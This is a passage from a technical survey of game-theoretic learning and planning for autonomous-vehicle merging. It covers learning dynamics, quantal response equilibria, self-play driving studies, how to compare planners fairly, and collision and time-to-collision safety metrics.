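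Some inertia is enough to fix this. If each vehicle keeps its old action half the time, then from either bad outcome there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, so they reach a convention after two rounds on average. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) cites a proof by Young that best responses with inertia reach a pure Nash equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting point, some sequence of single-player best responses leads to a pure equilibrium. Fleets that release software on different dates have this kind of inertia. But the paper also shows that with four or more players, or three players who have at least three actions each, no simple rule of this kind finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. These exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of players grows.

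In fictitious play, a rule that dates from 1951, each vehicle responds to the other's whole record instead of its last action. If two vehicles start with the same belief, they both go whenever the recorded share of Go is below 3/13, and both yield whenever it is above. The records converge to 3/13, which matches the mixed equilibrium, but the vehicles always choose the same action, so one never goes first while the other yields. Conflict happens in 23% of encounters, compared with 5.3% at the mixed equilibrium. Day-to-day play is what matters for a merge, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists many learning rules whose day-to-day play cycles or is even chaotic, despite good guarantees for average play.

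### Learning in small steps

Most machine learning changes behaviour gradually. In simultaneous gradient learning, each vehicle nudges its own strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other vehicle's strategy stayed the same. Let $x$ be the merging vehicle's probability of going and $y$ the mainline vehicle's. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 3 - 13y \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 3 - 13x$$

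with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The difference $x - y$ grows at a rate of 13 times itself, while the sum settles towards 6/13. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, as it was under the replicator equation for two populations. With a step size of 0.01, vehicles that start at 24% and 23% reach the convention "merging vehicle goes first" after about 50 steps. Vehicles that start exactly equal stay equal and approach 3/13, unless the step size exceeds 2/13. Then they overshoot by more each time, and they end up swinging between more going and more yielding, much as with simultaneous best responses.

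A gradient learner has to know how its payoff depends on its strategy. Reinforcement learning needs only the payoff the vehicle actually received. In one of the simplest versions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a vehicle that chose action $i$ and received $u$ updates its probabilities by

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \theta u (1 - p_i) \qquad\qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j - \theta u\, p_j \;\text{ for every other action } j$$

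where $\theta$ is a learning rate. The vehicle raises $p_i$ whenever it chooses $i$ and lowers it whenever it chooses something else. Weighting these changes by how often each choice occurs gives an expected change in $p_i$ of

$$\theta\, p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected payoff of action $i$ and $\bar u$ the vehicle's average payoff. This is the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin established the connection in 1997, and it gives the equation a second meaning. It can describe the habits of a population, or the average motion of two individual vehicles that learn from their own experience.

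We can apply the rule to the merging game by adding 10 to each payoff and dividing by 12, which makes conflict worth 0, mutual yielding 0.75, yielding alone 0.83 and going alone 1. If a vehicle has a 30% chance of going and $\theta$ is 0.1, going and getting through raises that chance to 37%. If it goes and meets another vehicle that goes, the chance stays at 30% because the reward is 0. A vehicle therefore doesn't learn directly from a crash, and learns to yield only because yielding is rewarded on other occasions.

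The replicator equation describes slow learners well but fast learners poorly, because the actual path is random and, with large steps, can end somewhere the equation would never lead. Suppose both vehicles start with a 10% chance of going. Each time both yield, they become more likely to yield again, because any positive reward, here 0.75, reinforces the action taken. With $\theta = 0.1$, the chance that neither ever goes again is about 6%, although mutual yielding isn't an equilibrium. With $\theta = 0.01$, it is about one in a trillion.

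### Learning as leader or follower

A leader that learns by gradients allows for the follower's reaction. It adds a second term to its own gradient, equal to the effect of the follower's action on the leader's payoff multiplied by the rate at which the follower changes that action in response:

$$\frac{du_L}{da_L} = \frac{\partial u_L}{\partial a_L} + \frac{\partial u_L}{\partial a_F}\cdot\frac{da_F}{da_L}$$

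The two cars that need 10 more metres between them move different distances depending on whether they learn simultaneously or one leads. Suppose they are now allowed to fall short of the 10 metres, but the shortfall is uncomfortable. Let the front car move up $a$ metres and the rear car drop back $b$ metres. The front car minimises $\tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12(10-a-b)^2$, and the rear car minimises $\tfrac12 b^2 + \tfrac12(10-a-b)^2$. Simultaneous gradient learning ends at the Nash equilibrium, where each car moves 3.3 metres. If the front car leads, it takes into account that the rear car drops back half a metre less for every metre the front car moves up, so the front car moves only 2 metres and the rear car moves 4.

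Leader-follower learning is less reliable in the merging game itself. If the merging vehicle leads and goes with probability $x$ below 3/13, the follower's best response is to go, and the leader's payoff is $-10x$. Reducing $x$ raises this payoff, so a leader that starts in this range learns to always yield and gets 0, whereas it would have learned to go and got 2 if it had started above 3/13. The follower's response switches abruptly at 3/13 and is constant elsewhere, so small changes in $x$ on one side of the threshold don't reveal the leader's payoffs on the other.

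The slower learner becomes the leader only if it observes the consequences of the other's reaction. In the example with the gap, suppose the rear car adapts a thousand times faster than the front car. If the front car computes its gradient as though $b$ were fixed, both cars end up moving 3.3 metres. If the front car instead tries different values of $a$ and compares the costs after the rear car has reacted, it settles at 2 metres.

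*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested this with people. Each participant used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on the participant's action $h$ and a hidden machine action $m$. The machine's cost was $\tfrac12 m^2 - hm + h^2$. Each of three groups of 20 people faced a machine with a different way of adapting.

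In the first experiment, the machine followed the gradient of its own cost at one of seven speeds. People's median actions matched the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and, at the fastest, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which was better for the human. The machine's gradient is $m - h$, so at an adaptation rate of 1 each step sets $m$ equal to $h$. The person then does best by choosing the action that gives them the best result once the machine has copied it. Chasnov and colleagues point out that changing the machine's speed would not have shifted the outcome if people had also been following gradients, because the speed of simultaneous gradient learning doesn't change where it can settle.

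In the second experiment, the machine's action was a linear function of the human's, plus a constant. After each pair of trials, the machine estimated how the person responded to it and adopted the function that was best for it given that estimate. Play moved towards an equilibrium in which each side's beliefs about the other's responses are correct. The shift was statistically significant in the strategies but not in the actions. Although the machine's predictions improved, its costs rose and the human's fell.

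In the third experiment, the machine tried slightly different slopes for its function, measured its own cost under each, and kept moving towards the slope with the lower cost. Over ten rounds, play shifted to the point where the machine's cost was lowest, which left the participants worse off. They still responded well to the costs they faced, but the machine shaped those costs.

The three experiments had comparable people, payoffs and starting points, so the learning rule evidently determined the equilibrium. The result doesn't transfer directly to merging, where payoffs change abruptly and no individual driver gets dozens of harmless trials against the same opponent, though a fleet does. If a company tuned how its mainline cars react to merging drivers and kept whichever version saved the most time, it would be running something like the third experiment on the public. Its cars could end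 up behaving like the mainline vehicle that benefits from committing to close the gap.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

For two vehicles with two actions each, sensible learning rules usually reach an equilibrium. More vehicles and more actions make this much harder. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that convergence results are typically limited to potential games, two-player zero-sum games and two-player games in which one player has only two actions.

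A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Two cars from different companies learn this way. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule in a broad deterministic class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. If two games differ only in the other vehicle's payoffs, a vehicle following such a rule must respond to the same behavior in the same way in both, even if the equilibria differ.

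Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction to uncoupled rules and consider every deterministic, memoryless rule, meaning that the current strategies alone determine the next ones. They prove that in some games any such rule has starting points from which play doesn't end at a Nash equilibrium. Their example is a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. This example depends on exact ties between payoffs, but they also find games that don't depend on such ties and in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria. In these approximate equilibria, a player can still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

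This theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, as Biggar and colleagues point out, and does not show that Nash equilibrium can't be learned at all, though it is often read that way. Under a weaker definition, the rule "pick an equilibrium and head straight for it" works in every game, but someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues describe two families of rules that converge in all games without special ties, and show that taking even one step of either would solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They conjecture that any convergent rule with easily computed steps would make Nash equilibria easy to compute in general.

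Learning rules can get around these theorems by using randomness and memory. Milionis and colleagues mention a random rule, also due to Hart and Mas-Colell, that almost always reaches an approximate equilibrium. A developer of road vehicles who adds a third car or a fourth manoeuvre still can't assume that learning will settle, and has to check.

### Drivers who choose well but not perfectly

The processes so far assume that a driver can tell which of two actions is better, however close they are. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, replaces this with players who choose better actions more often but not always. In the usual logit form, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

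$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(a')}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's expected payoff given how the other players behave, errors included. The rationality parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0, where choice is completely random, to infinity, where the player always picks the best action. Fisac and colleagues used the same formula for a driver responding to a car's action. In a QRE every player chooses this way, and all the probabilities have to be consistent with one another.

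In the merging game, Go is worth $3 - 13y$ more than Yield to the merging vehicle, so the conditions are

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(3-13y)}} \qquad\qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(3-13x)}}$$

There is always a solution with $x = y$. To test whether it is stable, suppose each vehicle gradually moves its probability towards its logit response. If the mainline vehicle becomes slightly less likely to go, the merging vehicle's response rises by $13\lambda x(1-x)$ times that amount. The disturbance dies away if this factor is below 1, but if it is above 1, each vehicle's change causes a larger one in the other, and a convention forms. The factor reaches 1 at a $\lambda$ of about 0.33, where each vehicle goes 36% of the time.

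| $\lambda$ | Chance of going (one vehicle, the other) | Both go | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 39%, 39% | 16% | 37% |
| 0.33 | 36%, 36% | 13% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 79%, 3% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 | 95%, 0.01% | 0.01% | 5% |

When $\lambda$ is above 0.33, either vehicle can be the one that usually goes, depending on small differences at the start. The symmetric solution still exists and approaches the 3/13 mixture as $\lambda$ grows, but it is no longer stable.

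Moderately noisy drivers can form a convention about who goes first, which makes conflict much rarer, but very noisy drivers can't. A driver with a $\lambda$ of 0.33 is very noisy and chooses an action worth 3 more than the alternative only 73% of the time. Below this threshold, two vehicles that respond simultaneously also settle at the symmetric solution instead of alternating between going and yielding.

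### EvoQRE

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses QRE to generate realistic background traffic for testing automated cars. Its agents drive in recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using a "world model", a pre-trained network that predicts how traffic will move. Each agent slowly updates its estimate of how good each action is, and quickly updates a policy that favours the better actions. The main runs had four agents, with $\lambda$ rising from 2 to 10 during training.

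The realism score is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to recorded human actions, in bits per action, so lower is better. EvoQRE scored 2.83, and a baseline that computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser form of the correlated equilibrium, scored 3.44. EvoQRE therefore gave the human actions about one and a half times the probability that the baseline did. Its collision rate was 1.2%, against 1.1% for the baseline, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points over five runs, so the gain in realism came with no measurable increase in collisions. But VBD, a generative model that does not solve for an equilibrium, scored 2.87, almost the same as EvoQRE, so human-like noise seems to matter more here than the equilibrium.

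Pham and colleagues also fitted $\lambda$ to human driving and got about 9.1 at highway merges and 5.4 at unprotected left turns, which they interpret as higher rationality at merges. These figures can't be compared with the 0.33 above, because $\lambda$ multiplies payoffs and so depends on their scale. For the same reason, the higher $\lambda$ at merges might mean that the reward function understates how much drivers care about merges. In the simulator, $\lambda$ can be used to adjust how dangerous the traffic is. Raising it from 2 to 15 cut the share of scenarios with a time to collision below 3 seconds from 34.2% to 8.1%.

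The convergence proof assumes that the game is nearly monotone around the equilibrium, which roughly means that the agents' adjustments do not reinforce each other by much. Pham and colleagues added random disturbances to the rewards to break this condition. Small disturbances did little harm, medium ones slowed convergence, and the largest made the agents cycle without settling. Raising the noise in the agents' choices restored convergence with medium disturbances. Merges may not meet the assumption, because in the merging game mutual reinforcement creates a convention above the threshold.

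There is also a problem with the equations. *EvoQRE* presents two forms of its learning dynamics as equivalent. With $\tau = 1/\lambda$ and $n$ actions, the first adds mutation, which moves probability towards random choice at a constant rate, and the second is a logit form:

$$\frac{d\pi_a}{dt} = \pi_a(Q_a - \bar Q) + \tau\left(\tfrac{1}{n} - \pi_a\right)$$

$$\frac{d \ln \pi_a}{dt} = Q_a - \bar Q - \tau \ln \pi_a + \tau \ln Z$$

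The two equations differ as printed. The first comes to rest at $\pi_a = (\tau/n)/(\tau + \bar Q - Q_a)$, which isn't the logit formula. The second leads to logit choice only if its last term is replaced with one that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, which the printed $Z$ doesn't do.

The difference is large where safety is at stake. Against a merging vehicle that is certain to go, a mainline driver with $\lambda = 1$ goes anyway 0.005% of the time under logit choice and 4.8% of the time under additive mutation. Logit drivers rarely make mistakes that would greatly reduce their payoff, whereas additive mutation produces mistakes at a steady rate, and learning has to remove them. The threshold for a convention also rises from 0.33 to about 0.40.

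The policy update in the paper's algorithm includes neither noise term. If the estimated values stayed fixed, the update would keep shifting probability toward the best action. Pham and colleagues report that the trained agents were close to logit choice, so the program they ran may well do more than the published update. The published theory doesn't account for the program's results.

They do test directly for equilibrium, which is rare in this literature. They froze all the agents but one and trained that one to do as well as it could. It gained 0.031 in value with a quick search and 0.048 with the most thorough one. These gains are small, so the agents were close to an equilibrium, at least within the world model.

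### Self-play at scale

In self-play, a driving policy learns by sharing the road with copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained such a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving in the Gigaflow simulator, without human data. Every road user runs the same neural network, but each has its own randomly weighted mix of rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying signals and so on. None can see another's reward weights, so each has to cope with both cautious and reckless neighbours.

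Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that cars learned to merge without being programmed to. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps (each step is one car's move), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they had begun to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, every car got through in all 100 trials. The researchers also saw zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns.

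This kind of turn-taking is a convention based on visible roles. Each copy of the network observes its lane and which vehicle is slightly ahead, so identical networks can still learn to act differently.

Cars running the finished policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents when every car used that policy and was set to prioritise safety. This shows that the cars' behaviours are compatible, but not that they form a Nash equilibrium. To show that, somebody would have to retrain one car against the rest and find that it gained nothing, as Pham and colleagues did. A car might gain a good deal, without causing a crash, by learning to push into gaps because all the others brake.

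A policy that drives well among copies of itself may still drive badly among other vehicles. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies in self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them during training. At-fault collisions with copies stayed close to zero. They were about ten times as common with cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and more training didn't help. Each policy had learned the best response to copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's randomised rewards with narrowing this gap, though this required a huge amount of training. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also varies the vehicles and reports that its policies carry over to recorded highway scenes they were not trained on.

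Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, put the problem in terms of equilibrium. Driving has many equilibria, and self-play may settle on an "alien" one that works well among copies and badly with people. Their remedy is to train a rough imitation of human driving first and then penalise the self-play policy for straying from it. With 30 minutes of human driving, the at-fault collision rate among replayed human drivers fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. (*SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play in a similar way, but to a large model of human driving.)

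The logit formula helps to explain why so little data could be enough. Replace completely random choice with a human habit $\pi_0$, so that a vehicle chooses each action in proportion to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda Q(a)}$. Suppose people go 60% of the time when merging and 40% of the time on the mainline. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this mild preference eliminates the opposite convention altogether. The only equilibrium left is one in which merging vehicles go 86% of the time and mainline vehicles 1%. The data only has to tip the balance, and the payoffs do the rest. At $\lambda = 1$ the opposite convention survives, so a weak anchor is no guarantee. (Cornelisse and colleagues measure the distance from human driving differently, so this formula is only an approximation to their method.)

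Their test has a serious limitation, which they acknowledge: the human cars replay recorded paths and don't react. In effect, each human car is a Stackelberg leader committed to its path, and the policy has to follow. A low collision rate therefore shows that the policy follows well, but not what would happen if people adapted to it. Policies trained directly against the recordings had even fewer at-fault collisions with the recorded cars (0.2–0.3%), but their rate among copies of themselves was 0.8–1.2%, compared with 0.2% for the anchored policy. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to 2.1–2.8%.

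Other attempts have been less successful. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their policies scored at most 30 out of 100 on a standard set of simulated routes where Gigaflow's scored 93. Some of the failures resemble those in the merging game. When a car pulled out to pass and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles sometimes yielded and then stayed stopped, because they had no rule for ending the standoff. The cars also tended to stop at stop signs only when another vehicle was coming. This is illegal, but it is a reasonable best response because the reward didn't penalise running a stop sign. Some cars also got round red lights by crossing into the oncoming lane, where the simulator had drawn no stop line.

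The other cars may not need to learn. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car in simulated traffic with training up to eleven copies together (self-play), using the same simulator and learning algorithm. The self-play versions did about as well as the single car on average across six evaluations, with no consistent advantage, despite twice as many training updates.

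## What a fair simulation comparison must hold fixed and measure

A fair comparison of Nash, Stackelberg and evolutionary planners is much harder than DriveZero's comparison of two training methods. Besides its game model, a planner contains a payoff function, a model that predicts how other vehicles will move, a solver, and a low-level controller that steers and brakes. If one planner crashes less than another, any of these could be the reason.

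Payoffs alone can greatly change the conflict rate. Suppose two planners both play the mixed Nash equilibrium of the merging game, but one assigns Conflict a payoff of −10 and the other −1,000. Two cars using −10 conflict in 5.3% of encounters, while two using −1,000 conflict in about one in 112,000. A study that used −1,000 for its Nash planner and −10 for its Stackelberg planner would credit Nash equilibrium with a gain that came from the payoffs.

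A planner based on evolutionary stability also needs a rule for turning population shares into one car's action, and that rule may affect the results more than the theory does.

The cleanest test would take one planner and replace only the step that picks the solution. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) partly does this, running three game models and one conventional model with the same car-following rules, acceleration limits and lane-change curve. It still attributes much of the difference in safety to other features, such as whether the cars play the game once or repeatedly and whether the model accounts for the end of the ramp.

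### What to keep equal

Besides the same payoffs, a fair comparison must give each method the same available actions, information, starting states and computing time, and the car must respond in the same way if the solver fails.

Giving every model the same actions includes giving them the same physical limits. Solernou and colleagues tested one model that was designed for braking at up to 6 m/s², and they reduced its limit to 4.6 m/s² to match the others. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33 m to stop at the higher limit and 43 m at the lower one. The common limit is fair, but a model tuned for stronger braking may perform worse under it than its designers found.

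Planners should also receive the same sensor data and the same information about the other driver. The same model originally estimated the other driver's aggressiveness from their behaviour, but Solernou and colleagues gave it the true value, which a car on the road could not obtain. In Stackelberg theory, the follower observes the leader's action, so the experimenter should keep that difference in information but make the follower detect the action through its sensors.

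Each planner should start from the same positions and speeds, with the same random seeds. Zhang and Tsiotras did this when they compared solvers, and also gave every solver the same stopping tolerance and a single processor thread. The problems still differed slightly, because iLQGames treats collision avoidance as a penalty and their own solver treats it as a hard constraint. The solver's initial guess should also be controlled, because it can determine which car goes first.

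A simulator can freeze the traffic while a planner computes, which hides the delay a slow solver would cause on the road. A car at 25 m/s travels more than 3 m in 130 milliseconds, roughly the time Zhang and Tsiotras's planner took to plan for four miniature race cars. Among the models Solernou and colleagues tested, the slowest took 154 seconds to compute an hour of simulated traffic, while each of the others took less than 10. A fair test sets the same time limit for all planners and keeps the traffic moving while they compute.

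A planner that runs out of time needs a fallback, such as braking or continuing with its last plan. Solvers are likely to fail in tight situations, which is also where cars crash, so a result labelled "Nash" may come from the fallback instead. All planners should share one fallback, and the study should report how often each planner used it and how often the solver found a real equilibrium. Without their correction step, Zhang and Tsiotras could not certify many of the solutions their solver converged to, particularly with more cars. Their success rate leaves out runs that never converged, so readers also need the number of runs that didn't converge.

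### The opponent decides much of the result

Even with all of this equal, a planner's conflict rate depends on the strategy it is paired with. The table below pairs some of the strategies from earlier sections in the merging game.

| Merging vehicle | Mainline vehicle | Conflict | Both yield | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Leader | 100% | 0% | −20 |
| Leader | Follower | 0% | 0% | 2 |
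| Follower | Follower | 0% | 100% | −2 |
| Mixed Nash | Mixed Nash | 5.3% | 59.2% | −1.54 |
| Mixed Nash | Always goes | 23% | 0% | −3.08 |
| Mixed Nash | Always yields | 0% | 77% | −1.08 |
| Mainline-first convention | Mainline-first convention | 0% | 0% | 2 |

The mixed Nash planner conflicts in 0% to 23% of encounters depending on the traffic, even though its own strategy stays the same. The experimenter's choice of traffic can also change which planner ranks higher, because a merging car that always goes does better than one that always yields only if fewer than 3/13 of mainline cars go.

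Stackelberg planners with agreed roles, cars following an evolved convention, and Nash planners that have settled on the same pure equilibrium all produce the same combined result, so measures of conflict or total payoff cannot distinguish them. The differences appear when the cars disagree. The comparison should therefore test each planner in both roles against copies of itself, the other planners and human-like traffic.

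Engle and colleagues simulated cars with full trajectory planners. When the cars followed paths from different Nash equilibria, they collided in most of the cases tested. When they also replanned at every step, they still collided in almost all scenarios. This looks inconsistent with the ALGAMES tests, where replanning removed most disagreements. The results probably differ because each car in the newer experiment returned to its preferred equilibrium at every step, while the ALGAMES cars disagreed only because of their initial guesses. Engle and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the effect is unclear.

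A "copy" of a learned planner can mean the same trained policy or one from another training run, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) therefore pairs policies from separate runs, which is called cross-play, and also tests them among recorded human traffic.

#### Human-like traffic

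Recorded cars can't react, so one may drive into a tested car that slows down where the original car didn't. *AETHER* (2026) ran four planners in the same scenes with recorded traffic and with simulated traffic that reacts. Collisions that weren't the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, an increase small enough to be chance. Most of the crashes in recorded traffic came from the test method, though the planners' ranking stayed the same. Nobody has checked whether the reactive traffic in *AETHER* matches real driving.

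A common alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that makes a car approach its preferred speed while keeping a safe gap to the car ahead. In its basic form it responds only to the car in front in its own lane, so it won't open a gap for a car still on the ramp. When *AETHER* replaced its traffic with a few IDM cars, about half of the episodes ended differently and the planners scored better, but the road was also emptier.

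Reactive traffic affects some planners more than others. *MDG* (2025) lists scores out of 100 on nuPlan, a standard set of recorded driving scenes. With traffic that doesn't react, Diffusion Planner scored 89.9 and GameFormer, whose design draws on game theory, scored 79.9. With reactive traffic, they scored 82.8 and 79.8, so Diffusion Planner's lead fell from ten points to three. The reactive cars in that benchmark normally use IDM, and *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with learned drivers that behave more realistically. A merging study would benefit from using more than one kind of traffic, since each differs from real traffic in a different way.

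### Measuring safety

Collisions are the least ambiguous measure, but researchers still have to decide which ones count. Cornelisse and colleagues report both total and at-fault collisions with recorded human traffic. A policy trained by plain self-play collided in 2.7% of scenarios, against 4.4% for one that imitated 52 days of human driving. Counting only at-fault collisions reverses the order, with 2.1% for self-play and 1.6% for imitation, though this gap is within the margin of error. Counting only at-fault collisions is especially problematic for merging, because a leader that cuts in and gets hit from behind might count as blameless under a rule that faults the rear car. A study should therefore report both figures.

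Because collisions are rare, most studies also count near-misses, usually by time to collision (TTC), which assumes that both vehicles continue as predicted. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) finds TTC useful when one car follows another but much less valid at intersections, where paths cross.

Averaging TTC is a mistake because a few uneventful moments can outweigh the dangerous ones. TTC grows without limit as the two vehicles' speeds become equal. Suppose planner A keeps a TTC of 5 seconds throughout a ten-second merge, while planner B has a TTC of 50 seconds for nine seconds and a TTC of 1 second for one second. Planner B's average is 45.1 seconds, about nine times planner A's, although it came much closer to a crash. Opening gaps cause a worse problem because the formula gives them a negative TTC. For a 20 m gap opening at 2 m/s, it gives −10 seconds, and averaging this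 with a dangerous 2 seconds gives −4 seconds, which has no meaning.

*Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) fits a bell curve to each controller's TTC values and compares the means. It treats a high mean as safe, but later describes two controllers with very low means, 0.37 and 0.50, as more conservative.

One way round the problem is to use the inverse, the closing speed divided by the gap, as *Understanding widely scattered traffic flows, the capacity drop, platoons, and times-to-collision* does. It is zero at equal speeds and negative when the gap opens. Another is to look only at the dangerous moments. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) credits Minderhoud and Bovy (2001) with two measures of this kind. Time exposed TTC is the total time spent below a threshold $TTC^*$, and time integrated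 TTC also takes into account how far below it the value falls:

$$TIT = \sum_{t:\; 0 \le TTC(t) \le TTC^*} \big(TTC^* - TTC(t)\big)\,\Delta t$$

With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, planner B has an exposed time of 1 second and a TIT of 0.5, while planner A has 0 on both. The threshold is a matter of judgement. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) uses 1.5 seconds but notes that values in the literature range up to 4 seconds. Studies should therefore fix the threshold in advance or show results for several.

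TTC also misses some dangers. Two cars driving 2 m apart at the same speed have no finite TTC, but if the front car brakes at 6 m/s², the rear car hits it in 0.8 seconds unless the rear car brakes too. TTC is a poor measure of severity as well. A car closing at 10 m/s from 20 m away and one closing at 20 m/s from 40 m away both have a TTC of 2 seconds, but the first has to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a crash and the second at 5 m/s². The deceleration rate to avoid a crash measures this required braking.

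Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. Measuring it requires no prediction, but it doesn't show whether someone had to brake hard to create the gap. Solernou and colleagues used the default thresholds of a US government tool, 1.5 seconds for time to collision and 5 seconds for PET. On a lane where a car passes every 2 seconds, ordinary following produces PETs well below 5 seconds, so that threshold excludes very little.

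Near-miss counts can also mislead if they leave out crashes. In the heaviest traffic that Solernou and colleagues simulated on a short ramp, one model had the fewest near-misses between merging cars and others but the most crashes, because its dangerous encounters ended in contact.

### Measuring comfort and efficiency

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is the usual measure of comfort. A low value isn't always good, since a car that fails to brake can have low jerk until it crashes, and braking hard to avoid a crash raises jerk even when it is the right response. Studies should measure jerk in both vehicles, because a Stackelberg leader can merge comfortably while the follower does all the braking.

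Averaging completion time over only the successful merges creates a similar problem, because a planner that abandons every difficult merge looks fast. Geary and colleagues avoided this by counting each failed run at the full time limit, although the choice of limit then affects the average.

Throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, and it reflects the delay that a merge causes to traffic further back. Experimenters can't measure it from a ten-second encounter between two cars, so they need to simulate a continuous flow of traffic. They also need to say what happens after a crash. On a real highway a crash blocks at least one lane, but if the simulator removes the wrecks or lets the cars drive on, a reckless planner's throughput may be misleadingly high.

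### How many runs are enough?

A planner that has no collisions in 100 runs may still be quite dangerous. If its true collision rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 runs, that is 3%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the planner would need about 3,000 runs without a collision.

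Comparing two planners is harder. Suppose each is run 100 times, and one has five collisions while the other has none. If they were equally safe, a total of five collisions would all fall to the same planner about 6% of the time. Giving both planners the same starting states helps because differences between easy and hard scenes cancel out, but many runs are still needed. *AETHER* reports a 4-percentage-point change in at-fault collisions across 656 paired episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10.

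The runs also have to be independent. A hundred runs from one starting position with slightly different noise provide little evidence about other positions, and a hundred tests of one trained network provide little evidence about what another training run would produce.

#### The distance to road safety

Large differences in safety do show up in tests. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track and found 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. Driverless cars in commercial service crash far less often. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles,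 or about 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places.

This rate can't be used as a direct benchmark for simulated merges, because the institute judged only 22% of the public-road crashes in its data serious enough for a typical driver to report, whereas most simulators count any contact. Waymo's published comparison also leaves freeways out of the human crash rates, so it is of little use for evaluating highway merging.

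The rate does indicate roughly how many simulated merges a safety claim would need. If a driverless car merged once every 10 miles and all 64 crashes happened at merges, it would crash once in 78,000 merges. Showing that a planner was at least as safe would then take about 234,000 simulated merges without a crash. After a hundred merges without a crash, the planner's crash rate could still be about 2,300 times as high as the driverless car's.

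## Merging and lane-change planners tested against each other

### Nash and Stackelberg with the same costs

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, gave an automated car one cost function and two ways of deciding, which they call Nash and Stackelberg. The car chooses an acceleration and whether to move left, move right or stay in its lane, while the car in the next lane chooses only an acceleration. The cost function penalizes small gaps and speed differences (safety), acceleration (comfort), and driving slower or faster than the lane allows (efficiency).

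The weights on these three terms define a driving style. An aggressive car puts 80% of the weight on efficiency and 10% each on safety and comfort. A normal car puts 50% on safety, 30% on comfort and 20% on efficiency. A conservative car puts 70% on safety, 20% on comfort and 10% on efficiency.

The simulations covered two scenarios. In the merge, the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s in a lane that is ending, and the other car is 2 m behind it in the next lane at 15 m/s. In the second, the automated car comes up behind a slow car on a curved three-lane highway, with a car in each neighbouring lane. The table shows how much lower the automated car's costs were with the Stackelberg method than with the one labelled Nash.

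| Scenario and style | Safety cost | Comfort cost | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, aggressive | −45% | −37% | −31% |
| Merge, normal | −22% | −20% | −22% |
| Merge, conservative | −21% | −1% | −16% |
| Overtaking, aggressive | −34% | −4% | −10% |
| Overtaking, normal | −31% | −26% | −27% |
| Overtaking, conservative (stays in lane) | −14% | −13% | −7% |

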